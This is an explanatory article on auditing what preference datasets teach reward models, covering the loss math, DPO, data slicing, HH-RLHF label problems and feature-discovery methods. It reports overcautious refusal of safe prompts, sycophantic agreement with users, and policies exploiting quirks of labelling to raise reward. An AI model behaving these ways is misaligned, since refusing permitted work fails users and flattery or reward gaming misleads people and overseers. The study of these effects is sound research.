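# Auditing what each part of a preference dataset teaches a reward model

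## Preference pairs, reward models and what it means for data to teach

A preference dataset is a collection of preference pairs, each containing a prompt and two possible responses, one marked chosen and the other rejected. Developers use these pairs late in a language model's training to shape qualities that are hard to write down as rules, such as helpfulness, tone and when to refuse. In the classic method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they first use the pairs to train a reward model, which gives any response a single score. They then use those scores to train the policy, the model that writes the responses.

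A preference pair records which response was chosen, but not why. Training on many pairs teaches a model whatever distinguishes the chosen responses from the rejected ones, which can include features the collectors never intended to reward, such as length or flattery. An audit tries to identify which parts of the dataset produced which behaviors in the trained model, ideally well enough to predict what would happen if those parts changed. That requires knowing what training does with a single pair.

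### How developers collect pairs

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the recipe behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, which later work still builds on. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The fine-tuned model then produced several responses to each prompt, and contractors ranked four to nine of them at a time, which yielded six to 36 pairs per ranking. The reward-model data covered 33,000 prompts.

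The contractors agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons, so more than a quarter of the labels could have been different if another contractor had made them. The labels also depended on the instructions. The team prioritized helpfulness to the user when collecting training data but asked contractors to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness when judging the finished models, so the labels and the final evaluation measured somewhat different things.

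*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes several ways to build preference pairs besides ranking. Many projects show an annotator two responses and a scale from "A much better" to "B much better", then reduce the answer to a binary label. Others collect a separate rating for each response and pair the top-rated one with a randomly picked lower one, as the builders of the UltraFeedback dataset did. Developers can also build some pairs without a judge. For a maths problem, they can pair a correct answer with an incorrect one. For an instruction like starting each sentence with the letter g, they can prompt a model once with the constraint and once without it, then pair the two responses.

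Lambert stresses that "chosen" means better than the other response, not necessarily correct. Both responses in a pair may be wrong, and the pair still goes into training.

### From pairs to scores

A reward model is usually a language model with a small linear layer on top that turns its internal representation of a response into one number. To tie that number to the labels, developers assume the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It puts the probability that a judge prefers response A to response B at σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training makes the recorded labels as probable as possible, which comes to minimising this loss, averaged over all pairs:

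loss = −log σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) )

The difference inside the brackets is the margin. The loss depends only on the margin, so adding 100 to every score leaves the loss unchanged. A score of 3.2 therefore means nothing by itself, and an auditor has to compare scores.

Training moves the model's parameters against the gradient of the loss:

∇loss = −(1 − σ(margin)) × ∇( r(chosen) − r(rejected) )

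The right-hand factor gives the direction that raises the chosen response's score relative to the rejected response's score. The left-hand factor is a weight between 0 and 1, equal to the probability the model currently assigns to the rejected response winning.

| Margin | Probability assigned to the label | Loss | Weight on the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.12 | 2.13 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
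| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

A pair that the reward model already ranks correctly by a margin of 4 gets less than a twentieth of the weight of a pair it cannot yet tell apart. If the model learns one kind of pair early, ten thousand more of that kind add little, so the number of pairs of each kind is a poor guide to how much the model learned from them.

The size of an update depends on the other factor as well as the weight. In *When Distance Distracts*, Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025) showed that this factor grows with the distance between the two responses in the reward model's final-layer representation. Among pairs with nearly equal margins, the size of the update still rose with distance. On RewardBench, a standard benchmark for reward models, the reasoning pairs had the smallest updates on average. Two solutions in such a pair may differ by one wrong step and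 have almost identical representations, so the pair can teach the model very little even when the model ranks it the wrong way round. When Xie and colleagues rescaled the loss to cancel the effect of distance, performance on the reasoning category improved by more than 5%.

### A pair that teaches two things

Suppose a reward model has access to only two features of a response, its accuracy and its length, and computes

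score = A × accuracy + L × length

with both weights, A and L, starting at zero. The collectors want to teach accuracy. Good answers in their data happen to run longer, so in every pair the chosen response is one unit more accurate and also one unit longer.

The margin of every pair is then A + L. Raising either weight raises the margin by the same amount, so each training step adds the step size times 1 − σ(A + L) to both weights. With a step size of 1, the first step takes both weights from 0 to 0.5. The margin is now 1 and 1 − σ(A + L) has dropped to 0.27, so the second step takes both weights to 0.77, and the third to 0.95. They keep growing, more and more slowly, and stay equal.

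This model ranks every training pair correctly and would also score 100% on held-out pairs collected in the same way. But the data, which was meant to teach accuracy, has taught the model to reward length equally. An accurate response ties with a rival that is one unit less accurate and one unit longer, and loses if the rival is two units longer.

More pairs of the same kind would not help the reward model separate accuracy from length, because the more accurate response is always longer in them. Adding pairs in which the more accurate response is shorter would help. If it were one unit shorter in half the pairs, the opposing effects on L would cancel exactly and L would stay at zero.

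The final weights also depend on their starting values. Both weights receive the same increments, so training on these data raises their sum but leaves the difference between them unchanged. A model that starts with L one unit above A also ends with L one unit above A, even though it has fitted every label.

Real reward models have thousands of internal features, most of them without names. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, derived the general version of the example. If training adjusts only the final linear layer, one step on one pair changes the score of any other response by

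step size × (1 − σ(margin)) × ⟨ h(other), h(chosen) − h(rejected) ⟩

Here h is the model's internal representation of a response, and the angle brackets denote an inner product, which is large when two vectors point the same way. The other response's score rises if it resembles the chosen response more than the rejected one in the features that the representation captures. In the toy case, a response that is merely long has h = (0, 1) and the difference between chosen and rejected is (1, 1), so the inner product is 1 and the response's score rises.

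The labellers in this example correctly picked the more accurate response every time. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) deal with a worse case, in which labellers favour responses that are long, or that agree with or flatter the user, regardless of quality. The update rule is the same in both cases, and an auditor cannot tell from a high score for length in the finished reward model which of the two happened.

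### From scores to a policy

Ouyang and colleagues trained their policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty holds the policy close to the SFT model from which it started, since the reward model is less reliable on text unlike its training data. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, use a known result about where this process would end if it worked perfectly:

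π(response) is proportional to π₀(response) × exp( r(response) / β )

Here π is the probability that the trained policy gives a response, π₀ is the probability under the starting model, and β is the strength of the penalty. The trained policy depends on the reward model, the starting model and β. Suppose the starting model gives a short answer 99 times in 100 and a long one once, and the reward model scores the long one 2 points higher. With β = 1, the trained policy gives the long answer about 7% of the time. With β = 0.5, this rises to about 36%, with the same data and reward model.

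Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, runs this formula backwards. If a reward determines the best policy, then a policy implies a reward, namely β log(π/π₀), up to a constant that cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. Putting this implicit reward into the Bradley–Terry loss gives a loss that trains the policy directly on the pairs:

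loss = −log σ( β log[π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)] )

There is no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. The gradient has the same kind of weight as before, so pairs that the implicit reward already ranks correctly by a wide margin again contribute little to it.

Many experiments on what preference data teaches use DPO. Their results are relevant to reward models because both methods use the same pairs and the same form of loss, and both can learn an accidental regularity in the pairs. But the two kinds of model can generalize very differently to new responses. Razin and colleagues trained explicit reward models and DPO-style implicit ones from the same four small language models, using pairs in which the chosen response agreed with a statement and the rejected one disagreed. Both kinds fitted these responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit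 models stayed at 100% accuracy, while the implicit ones fell to about 2%, ranking nearly every pair backwards. The implicit reward depends on the probability of particular words, so raising the reward for one phrasing can lower it for another with the same meaning.

That test was deliberately minimal, with four hand-written responses on each side. In the team's larger experiments, explicit models again did better on paraphrased and translated responses, but implicit models did as well or better when the subject changed, for instance from chat to maths or code. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024), which compared the two kinds using models of 2 to 7 billion parameters, found that implicit models consistently did worse. A DPO result is therefore decent evidence of which preference a set of pairs teaches, but weaker evidence of how far a reward model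 would generalize that preference to differently worded text. Supervised fine-tuning resembles reward model training even less, because it trains a model to imitate single responses without contrasting chosen and rejected ones.

### Four meanings of "what the data teaches"

The phrase covers four separate questions, and one dataset can give a different answer to each.

Preference data can only measure preferences about features that differ between paired responses. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. If both responses in every pair express secular values, or both express traditional ones, no set of labels could show a preference between secular and traditional values. An auditor can check which features differ before anyone labels the pairs. The toy dataset above can measure only the combined effect of accuracy and length.

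*What do the labels favour?* The labels favour a feature if it predicts which response was chosen. This is a statistical fact about the dataset, and it can hold even if no labeller cared about the feature. The toy labels favour length exactly as much as accuracy. Movva and colleagues note that the features they find may not have caused anyone's choice, but that a model can learn them anyway.

A trained reward model can score the rejected response above the preferred one, even on pairs it was trained on. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, shuffling the order of the data each time. For about 25% of the training pairs, the rejected response received a higher average score across the ten models than the preferred one. Many of those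 labels are probably wrong, and in those cases it is better that the models did not fit them.

A reward model can also have preferences that did not come from its labels. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from two base models, Llama and Gemma, on the same pairs with the same settings. They used the reward models to score one-word answers to the question of what the greatest thing ever is. The Llama-based model ranked words about individual achievement higher than the Gemma-based model did, and ranked words about relationships lower. With about 77,000 pairs, the gap narrowed early in training but stopped closing roughly a third of the way through. It took about 100,000 pairs or more to reduce the gap substantially, and models built on a third base, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000. This gap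 is a milder version of the unchanging one between A and L in the toy model, because more data does reduce it.

The data still has a large effect on what a reward model learns. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, held the base model fixed and changed the preference pairs. For a request for an email address, their harmlessness-only reward model scored a refusal above an informative answer, and their helpfulness-only model did the reverse.

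The final policy's behaviour also depends on the starting model, the strength of the penalty and how easy each route to a higher score is. A policy trained against the toy reward model can raise its score by being right more often or by writing more, and writing more is usually easier. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) warned that training gives models an incentive to exploit quirks of the labelling process. It added that asking the same pool of labellers to judge the result shows only that the policy fits their judgements, not whether those judgements capture what matters.

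An audit has to state which of these four questions it tests. If chosen responses contain more bullet points than rejected ones, that is a finding about the labels, and showing that a reward model learned the preference requires a trained reward model. DPO trains no explicit reward model, so an increase in bullet points after a DPO run is evidence about the policy.

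## Dividing the dataset into slices by skill

To connect a behaviour to part of a preference dataset, an auditor first has to divide the data, ideally into slices that each teach one skill. What a pair teaches depends on how its two responses differ, so the auditor should group pairs by that difference. Most of the easy methods instead group them by other properties, usually the prompt or the source.

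### Four skills, defined by their pairs

The table gives a pair that would teach each of four common skills and little else.

| Skill | Prompt | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | Name three causes of the First World War, one per line | Clear and well formed | Same causes, but repetitive and garbled |
| Factuality | Same prompt | Three real causes | Equally clear, but one cause is invented |
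| Instruction following | Same prompt | Three causes on three lines | Five real causes in one paragraph |
| Harmlessness | Find a stranger's home address | Declines and explains why | Supplies the address, fluently and accurately |

Real pairs are rarely this clean, because two responses sampled independently usually differ in several ways at once. Harmlessness can also conflict with instruction following, because a refusal does not do what the user asked. Helpfulness, the word most collectors use, is an overall judgment that mixes several skills.

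Seven datasets recur in the research on this subject. LMArena is a website where visitors vote on which of two anonymous models gave the better answer. Tulu 3 and Dolci are data mixes that the Allen Institute for AI built to train its open models.

| Dataset | Size | Source of the labels | Intended skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 160,800 training pairs | Crowdworkers | Helpfulness, harmlessness |
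| UltraFeedback | Over 60,000 prompts | GPT-4 ratings | Instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness |
| HelpSteer | 37,000 rated responses; 10,681 pairs in HelpSteer2 | Human ratings | Helpfulness, with four narrower attributes |
| LMArena | Varies by release | Visitors' votes | None set; visitors write their own prompts |
| Community Alignment | Almost 200,000 comparisons | Annotators in five countries | Fit to people with differing values |
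| Tulu 3 | 272,898 pairs | Mostly language-model judges | General, including maths and code |
| Dolci | Varies by release | Language-model judges, and pairings of a stronger with a weaker model | General |

*When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed et al., 2025) found substantial overlap between Tulu 3 and UltraFeedback, so similar results on the two are weaker confirmation than similar results on independent datasets would be.

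### Slicing by source

Slicing by source takes no extra work if each pair is labeled with its source dataset, but it separates skills only if each dataset's pairs match its stated purpose. In *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Sidahmed, Phatale and colleagues (2024) used the harmless part of HH-RLHF for harmlessness and the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, whose labels come from Reddit votes, for helpfulness. Their fully trained reward models reached about 77% accuracy on harmlessness and 83% on helpfulness. That gap doesn't show which skill is harder to learn, because the two sources also differ in their prompts, writers and judges.

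Preference data for one skill can also change a model's performance on others. Code-Preference-Pairs contains about 55,000 pairs in which the rejected program has a planted bug. The chosen program also carries inline explanations, so the labels favour commented code as well as working code. Djuhera and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on these pairs with DPO, and its score on HumanEval, a programming test, rose from 57.9% to 70.7%. Its score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, also rose from 46.8% to 56.2%, nearly as much as it gained from the whole Tulu 3 mix. Its score on a set of science exam questions fell by ten points. A Qwen model trained on the same pairs improved at programming, but its scores on the other two tests barely changed, so the effects outside programming depended on the starting model as well as the data.

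Preference datasets that mix several sources can be hard to divide. According to Djuhera and colleagues, this is true of Tulu 3, which inherits pairs from more than seven datasets and lacks metadata for individual pairs.

### The split in HH-RLHF

HH-RLHF comes already divided into a helpful part, with about 73% of the pairs, and a harmless part with the rest, so using this split also takes no extra labeling. The split assumes that the chosen responses in the harmless part have harmlessness in common. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) tested that assumption in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*.

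Crowdworkers had different instructions for the helpful and harmless parts of the dataset. For the helpful part, they asked a model for advice or assistance and picked the more helpful of two responses, considering quality, comprehensiveness and factual accuracy. For the harmless part, they tried to provoke harmful responses and then identified the more harmful of the two, considering only harm. A response could therefore be preferred because it was useless, or because it was slightly less harmful than a terrible alternative. The collectors deliberately left harm undefined, hoping for more varied data.

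The prompts vary as much as those instructions suggest. Chehbouni and colleagues clustered them and named ten groups, including theft, privacy, violence, drugs and racist language. They called one group "irrelevant"; it included prompts such as a question about what noises dinosaurs made. The helpful and harmless parts of the dataset share only one topic, small talk between user and assistant. The helpful part has many conversations about cooking, history and holidays. Words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the harmless part, while "old" and "young" appear more often in the helpful part.

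The team then read the chosen responses. They drew up three categories from 400 conversations and applied them to a random tenth of the harmless part, about 4,200 conversations:

- 11.8% were acceptable: the assistant refused for safety reasons, or explained the problem and gave advice.
- 44.5% were unhelpful. The assistant did not understand, repeated the question or produced nonsense such as a string of symbols.
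- 43.7% were harmful, and had won only because the other response was worse.

In one pair, a user wants to frame a homeless man for murder. Both responses go along with the plan, and the chosen one only suggests picking a different homeless person. The label is correct under the instructions because it marks the less harmful response, but the chosen response is not an example of harmless behaviour.

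To see what models learn from this, Chehbouni and colleagues trained three older base models with no earlier safety training that could confuse the result. They trained each model to imitate the chosen responses for one pass through the data (SFT), then ran two passes of DPO. One version used only the helpful part of the dataset, a second used the full dataset, and a third used the full dataset minus every pair whose prompt contained one of 50 identity terms. They tested all of them on XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones and 200 unsafe prompts.

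| Model | Helpful part only | Full dataset | Identity terms removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 0.1 / 0.1 | 33.7 / 61.2 | 23.2 / 49.2 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.1 / 1.4 | 16.0 / 44.2 | 17.2 / 39.3 |
| OPT 2.7B | 0.1 / 1.0 | 26.0 / 62.5 | 21.4 / 59.3 |

*Percentage of safe prompts refused / percentage of unsafe prompts refused.*

Adding the harmless part produced refusals, including many refusals of safe prompts. But the test also counts some confused responses as refusals, because it counts any response containing a phrase such as "I'm sorry", and the trained models often apologised for not understanding. When asked how to terminate a contract, for example, the Pythia model trained on the full dataset replied that it did not understand the question and asked the user to rephrase it. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of the GPT-2 model's outputs after training on the full dataset and in 0.1%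 after training on the helpful part alone. This is to be expected, since nearly half the chosen responses in the harmless part are failures.

The training also made outputs less toxic. On a separate set of toxic prompts, the chance that GPT-2 would produce at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts fell from 54% to 16%.

The GPT-2 model trained on the full dataset refused 92% of safe prompts containing "African American" and 88% of those containing "hispanic", but only 20% of those containing "older". Removing the pairs with identity terms, about 4% of the dataset, lowered refusal rates in five of the six comparisons in the table. This supports the idea that the models had linked those words with harm. The evidence would be stronger if the experiment had included a control model trained with the same number of random pairs removed.

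These results all concern policies, and because SFT on the chosen responses came first, we cannot separate the effect of imitation from that of the comparisons. Experiments that train a separate reward model on each part are a better test of what the labels teach a reward model.

The audit by Chehbouni and colleagues suggests that some of the supposed trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness comes from this particular dataset. Of 100 prominent papers that cite the dataset's original study, about half mention the trade-off, often as an unavoidable consequence of making models safe. Some of the conflict is real, as the researchers concede, because a fully helpful model would explain how to kill someone, but refusing to explain how to end a contract doesn't make anyone safer.

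### Slicing by rated attributes

Raters can score each response on several attributes, and an auditor can then group pairs by the attribute on which the two responses differ most. *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) collected such ratings to show why one response is better than another, which an ordinary preference label leaves out. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) did the same with responses from stronger models.

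Ratings of this quality are expensive. The HelpSteer2 project hired about 1,000 people, collected at least three ratings of every response and threw away roughly half of all annotations. Agreement on helpfulness, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), rose from 0.47 in the first round to 0.71 after clearer guidelines and quality control. The final figure was 0.79, partly because the team's last step was to drop the responses raters disagreed about most.

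| Attribute | Mean score (0 to 4) | Correlation with helpfulness | Agreement between raters (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 2.87 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Correctness | 2.96 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Coherence | 3.64 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Complexity | 1.70 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Verbosity | 2.00 | 0.06 | 0.55 |

Slicing by attribute assumes that the attributes vary separately, but correctness and helpfulness barely do. Their ratings have a correlation of 0.94, so they share about 89% of their variance. The published standard deviations (about 1.27 for each) imply that the difference between a response's two ratings has a standard deviation of only 0.43 points. Few responses score very differently on the two attributes, so an auditor who made a "correctness" slice and a "helpfulness" slice would get mostly the same pairs in both.

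These correlations are computed across all responses to all prompts, but a preference pair depends on the difference between two responses to the same prompt. Differences in ratings could be more or less correlated than the ratings themselves, so an auditor should compute that correlation before relying on the ratings.

The attributes also don't match the four skills. HelpSteer2's guidelines combine factual accuracy and task completion into a single correctness rating, so a low score may mean a false statement or a missed requirement. Sometimes a missed requirement doesn't lower the score. In one of the guidelines' examples, the prompt asks for a "Yes or No" answer. One response is "No", and the other is a full sentence with the same meaning. Both get full marks for correctness and coherence, and only the helpfulness score (4 against 3) and the style ratings differ. A slice built from correctness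 gaps would miss this pair, even though it clearly teaches instruction following.

UltraFeedback's four attributes are closer to the skills in the first table, because they separate instruction following from truthfulness. GPT-4 supplied the ratings, which makes them much cheaper than human ones but dependent on one model's judgement. *UltraFeedback* (2023) reports a small benefit from scoring the attributes separately. Reward models trained on its data mixed with other open datasets improved by 4.2 percentage points with the fine-grained scores and by 3.1 with the single overall scores. The attributes may not explain the whole difference, since GPT-4 saw all four responses to a prompt together when giving fine-grained scores but only one at a time when giving overall scores. Djuhera and colleagues also found pairs in UltraFeedback whose two responses have the same score, so the choice between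 them was arbitrary.

Collectors can also ask annotators to compare the same pair of responses twice, on separate criteria. The annotators of BeaverTails, a safety dataset, ranked responses once for harmfulness and once for helpfulness. A classifier run by Chehbouni and colleagues labeled 19% of the dataset's harmless responses unhelpful, well below the share in HH-RLHF.

Ratings can also be used to adjust how much each attribute counts toward the reward. Wang and colleagues trained their HelpSteer2 reward models to predict all five attributes by regression, rather than with the Bradley–Terry loss, and combined the predictions into one score. For the 70-billion-parameter model, they gave verbosity a weight of −0.4. Attributes can't be weighted separately in this way when a model is trained only on chosen and rejected labels.

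### Tags from a language model, and clusters

A language model can tag every pair in a dataset that has no ratings. Djuhera and colleagues had Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct assign each prompt in five DPO datasets to one of 12 task categories and rate its difficulty and quality. This takes a few model calls per pair, which is feasible for hundreds of thousands of pairs. Requests for information were the largest category in all four general datasets, making up 49% of UltraFeedback and 51% of HelpSteer2.

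Task categories can be a poor guide to what a pair teaches because they describe the prompt. A pair tagged "maths" may teach formatting if both solutions are correct and one is better laid out. Tag counts can also be unstable. Djuhera and colleagues put maths at 17% of Tulu 3 and information seeking at 38% in one comparison, but at 5.3% and 48.6% in another. This discrepancy matters to anyone deciding how much maths data to add.

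Tags can come closer to describing how two responses differ. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a language model read each prompt with both responses and recorded five attributes: the task category, how objective the preference is, how controversial it is, the qualities a user would want in a good response, and a guideline for judging that particular pair. Human annotators corrected these attributes in the portion of the data they verified. A list of desirable qualities doesn't show which quality the two responses differed in, so to slice by skill, an auditor would have to ask the tagger that directly.

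Some categories may be too subtle for a model to sort reliably. Chehbouni and colleagues tried prompting Llama 3 70B with a few examples to sort responses into acceptable, unhelpful and harmful, but gave up because the output was too noisy. A small classifier trained on their own labels did better, with 81% accuracy on harmful responses and 79% on unhelpful ones, but its accuracy was only 52% on acceptable responses, which are the ones a harmlessness slice should contain.

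Clustering doesn't require categories chosen in advance. A program turns each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar texts near each other, and groups the neighbours. A person then reads some examples and names the groups. Clustering takes very few resources and is good at finding unexpected content. It assumes that texts with similar embeddings involve the same skill, which is often false because embeddings mostly reflect subject matter. Of the ten clusters in HH-RLHF, nine are kinds of harm and one holds the irrelevant prompts, and none separates good refusals from confused ones. Some algorithms also put texts into clusters where they don't belong. Chehbouni and colleagues fitted separate topic models to the two parts of HH-RLHF for this reason. Newer methods instead look for features that distinguish the two responses within a pair, which is closer to what an auditor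 needs.

### Do current pairs still differ in fluency?

Few responses may differ enough in fluency to fill a fluency slice. The average coherence rating rose from 3.30 out of 4 in HelpSteer to 3.64 in HelpSteer2, and Wang and colleagues concluded that coherence was no longer a challenge for the stronger models that generated the newer responses. The correlation between coherence and helpfulness fell from 0.63 to 0.50, while the correlation between correctness and helpfulness rose from 0.85 to 0.94. When nearly every response reads well, which one is better depends on accuracy and completeness. The high ratings also partly explain the low agreement on coherence (kappa of 0.43), because when most scores are near the maximum, chance agreement is high and the remaining differences are small.

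HelpSteer2 dates from 2024, and models have improved a great deal since, so fluency differences are probably even rarer in pairs sampled from recent strong models. The older HH-RLHF dataset, however, contains nonsensical responses, and in its harmless part some of them are the *chosen* ones because they contain nothing harmful. A fluency slice taken from that part could teach a reward model to prefer less fluent responses.

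### Checking a slicing before using it

Two taggers, human or machine, should first label the same sample independently. Cohen's kappa corrects their raw agreement for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chehbouni and colleagues labelled 400 harmless conversations a second time and got a kappa of 0.50. Given the sizes of their categories, chance agreement is about 40%, so the two sets of labels must have matched on roughly 70% of conversations. The share of each category barely changed, so their estimate that about 12% of chosen responses are acceptable is fairly reliable. But a slice made of the individual conversations labelled acceptable would contain many that another reader would have put in a different category.

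Two taggers can make the same mistake, so high agreement doesn't guarantee that the tags are right. Someone has to read pairs from each slice, with both responses side by side, and count how many differ in the intended skill. A modest random sample is enough for a rough estimate. If 80 of 100 pairs differ in that skill, the true share in the slice is probably between 72% and 88%.

The third check is to compute the average length of chosen and rejected responses in each slice. This takes minutes and can expose a serious confound. Chehbouni and colleagues report lengths for all of HH-RLHF and for its helpful part, so the lengths for the harmless part can be found by subtraction.

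| Training pairs | Chosen (tokens) | Rejected (tokens) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole dataset | 72.7 | 69.6 | +3.1 |
| Helpful part | 84.7 | 76.5 | +8.2 |
| Harmless part (derived) | about 39 | about 50 | about −11 |

The held-out test pairs show the same reversal: in the harmless part, chosen responses are about 41 tokens long and rejected ones about 51. Length looks almost irrelevant across the whole dataset because the opposite tendencies in the two parts nearly cancel. A reward model trained on the helpful part could learn to reward length, and one trained on the harmless part could learn to penalise it. If the two models scored a long, careful refusal differently, the cause might be how they score length rather than harm. An auditor can test for this by retraining on pairs from each slice whose responses are about equally long.

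## Measuring what separates chosen from rejected responses

An auditor can compare the average lengths of chosen and rejected responses. More generally, for any feature on which paired responses differ, the auditor can calculate how often annotators chose the response with more of it. Length is easy to measure because a program can count words. Hedging, flattery and refusal need a reader to identify them, and the auditor may never think of some features that matter.

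### Features fixed in advance

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) suspected that preference labels reward sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, they had GPT-4 compare the two responses in 15,000 pairs from the helpful part of HH-RLHF on 23 features, such as truthfulness, assertiveness and agreement with the user's beliefs. They then fit a logistic regression to predict the labels from all 23 features at once.

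The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out labels, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data (roughly 72%). With the other features held equal, no single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one, and the labels also favoured truthful responses.

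The researchers chose the 23 features themselves. If the labels had favoured bullet points but bullet points weren't on the list, the regression would have missed the effect or attributed it to a listed feature that often appears with them.

### From response pairs to named features

Movva and colleagues developed a way to get the features from the data instead. In their terms, a *measurable preference* is a feature on which paired responses differ, and an *expressed preference* is a feature that predicts which response annotators chose.

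The method has five steps:

1. An embedding model from OpenAI turns each response into a list of 1,536 numbers. Subtracting response B's list from response A's leaves a vector that describes how the two differ. Which response counts as A is random.
2. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns to rebuild these difference vectors from 32 features, with only about four active in an average pair. The features have signs. If one stands for emojis, a positive value means that A has more of them, a negative value means that B does, and zero means no notable difference.
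3. For each feature, GPT-5 reads five pairs with high values and writes a short description of what distinguishes the responses.
4. A smaller model, GPT-5 mini, sees the description and 300 other pairs, and picks the response that fits the description better. The researchers keep the feature only if these picks correlate significantly with its values.
5. A logistic regression estimates how well the feature predicts the label.

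Only the last step uses the labels, so a developer could run the others before paying any annotators. Comparing two datasets shows why that would be useful. Annotators for PRISM, a collection of conversations about values and contested topics, had the same instructions as those for Community Alignment. But PRISM's responses were independent samples from 21 models, while Community Alignment's came from asking one model for four responses with diverse values. The features in PRISM mostly concern tone, style and whether the response engages with the question, whereas those in Community Alignment concern content, such as sustainability, luxury or tradition.

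Between 16 and 31 of the 32 features passed the fourth step, depending on the dataset, but the test is lenient. With 300 pairs and a correction for testing 32 features, a description can pass with a correlation of about 0.18, which means it accounts for only 3% of the variation in its feature. Movva and colleagues treat the descriptions as a starting point and advise reading pairs with a range of feature values.

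### The regression and the change in win rate

For each feature, Movva and colleagues fit

Pr(A chosen) = σ( α + β × z + γ × ℓ )

Here z is the feature's value, ℓ is the difference in word count between A and B, and σ is the same function as in the Bradley–Terry model. Both z and ℓ are rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The coefficient β measures how strongly the feature predicts the label among pairs with the same difference in length. If β is 0.4, raising z by one standard deviation multiplies the odds that A wins by e^0.4, or about 1.5.

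Odds are hard to picture, so the team also reports a change in win rate. They drop pairs in which the feature is inactive, replace z with 1 if A has more of the feature and 0 if B does, refit the regression, and average this quantity over the pairs:

change in win rate = σ( α + β + γ × ℓ ) − σ( α + γ × ℓ )

The change is A's predicted chance of winning when A has more of the feature, minus A's chance when B has more. Because the order of the responses is random, the two chances add up to 100%. A change of −31% means that the response with more of the feature wins about 35% of the time and the other response wins about 65%.

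Controlling for length can hide part of a feature's effect. Detailed explanation, for example, makes a response longer, and if annotators like the extra length, the regression attributes that part of the effect to the length term ℓ.

Each regression contains one feature plus length, so two overlapping features can both get credit for the same effect. The overlap among the strongest features seems modest. When Movva and colleagues put the top ten features from each of five datasets into one regression per dataset, 47 of the 50 still predicted the labels.

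### How much the features explain

To see how much the features miss, the team fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model as a reward model on each dataset. They compared predictions using AUC, the probability that a predictor scores a random pair that response A won higher than a random pair that response B won. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Dataset | SAE features | Full embeddings | Reward model | Features' share of the reward model's gain over chance |
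|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.789 | 30% |
| Average | 0.672 | 0.703 | 0.766 | 67% |

About four active features per pair capture two-thirds of the achievable gain, which is a lot for so few features. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences* reports a similar result: across six datasets, 5 to 10 concepts accounted for much of what text embeddings can predict.

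HH-RLHF is the exception. Sharma and colleagues nearly matched a large reward model on the helpful part of this dataset with 23 simple features, so Movva and colleagues' suggestion that simple rules explain some datasets less well than others doesn't seem to account for it. The comparison is rough because the two results use different measures and selections of pairs, but it suggests that the embeddings are the main limitation. Even before the SAE compresses them, they capture only about half of the reward model's gain on HH-RLHF.

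Another likely cause is that a feature has the same coefficient for every prompt. Annotators had different instructions for the helpful and harmless parts of HH-RLHF, so they may have preferred a deflection in one part and rejected it in the other.

Community Alignment provides an independent check because its annotators explained some of their choices in writing. For 5,000 pairs, a language model judged whether the explanation mentioned any of the four active features. It found a match for 60.4% of explanations, compared with 33.3% for four inactive features drawn at random. The judge was told to count a match even if the annotator liked something the feature's description rejected, so the result is evidence that the features are relevant, but not that their effects run in a particular direction.

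### What the labels favour

The table gives some of the expressed preferences that Movva and colleagues found.

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31% | 16% |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19% | 45% |
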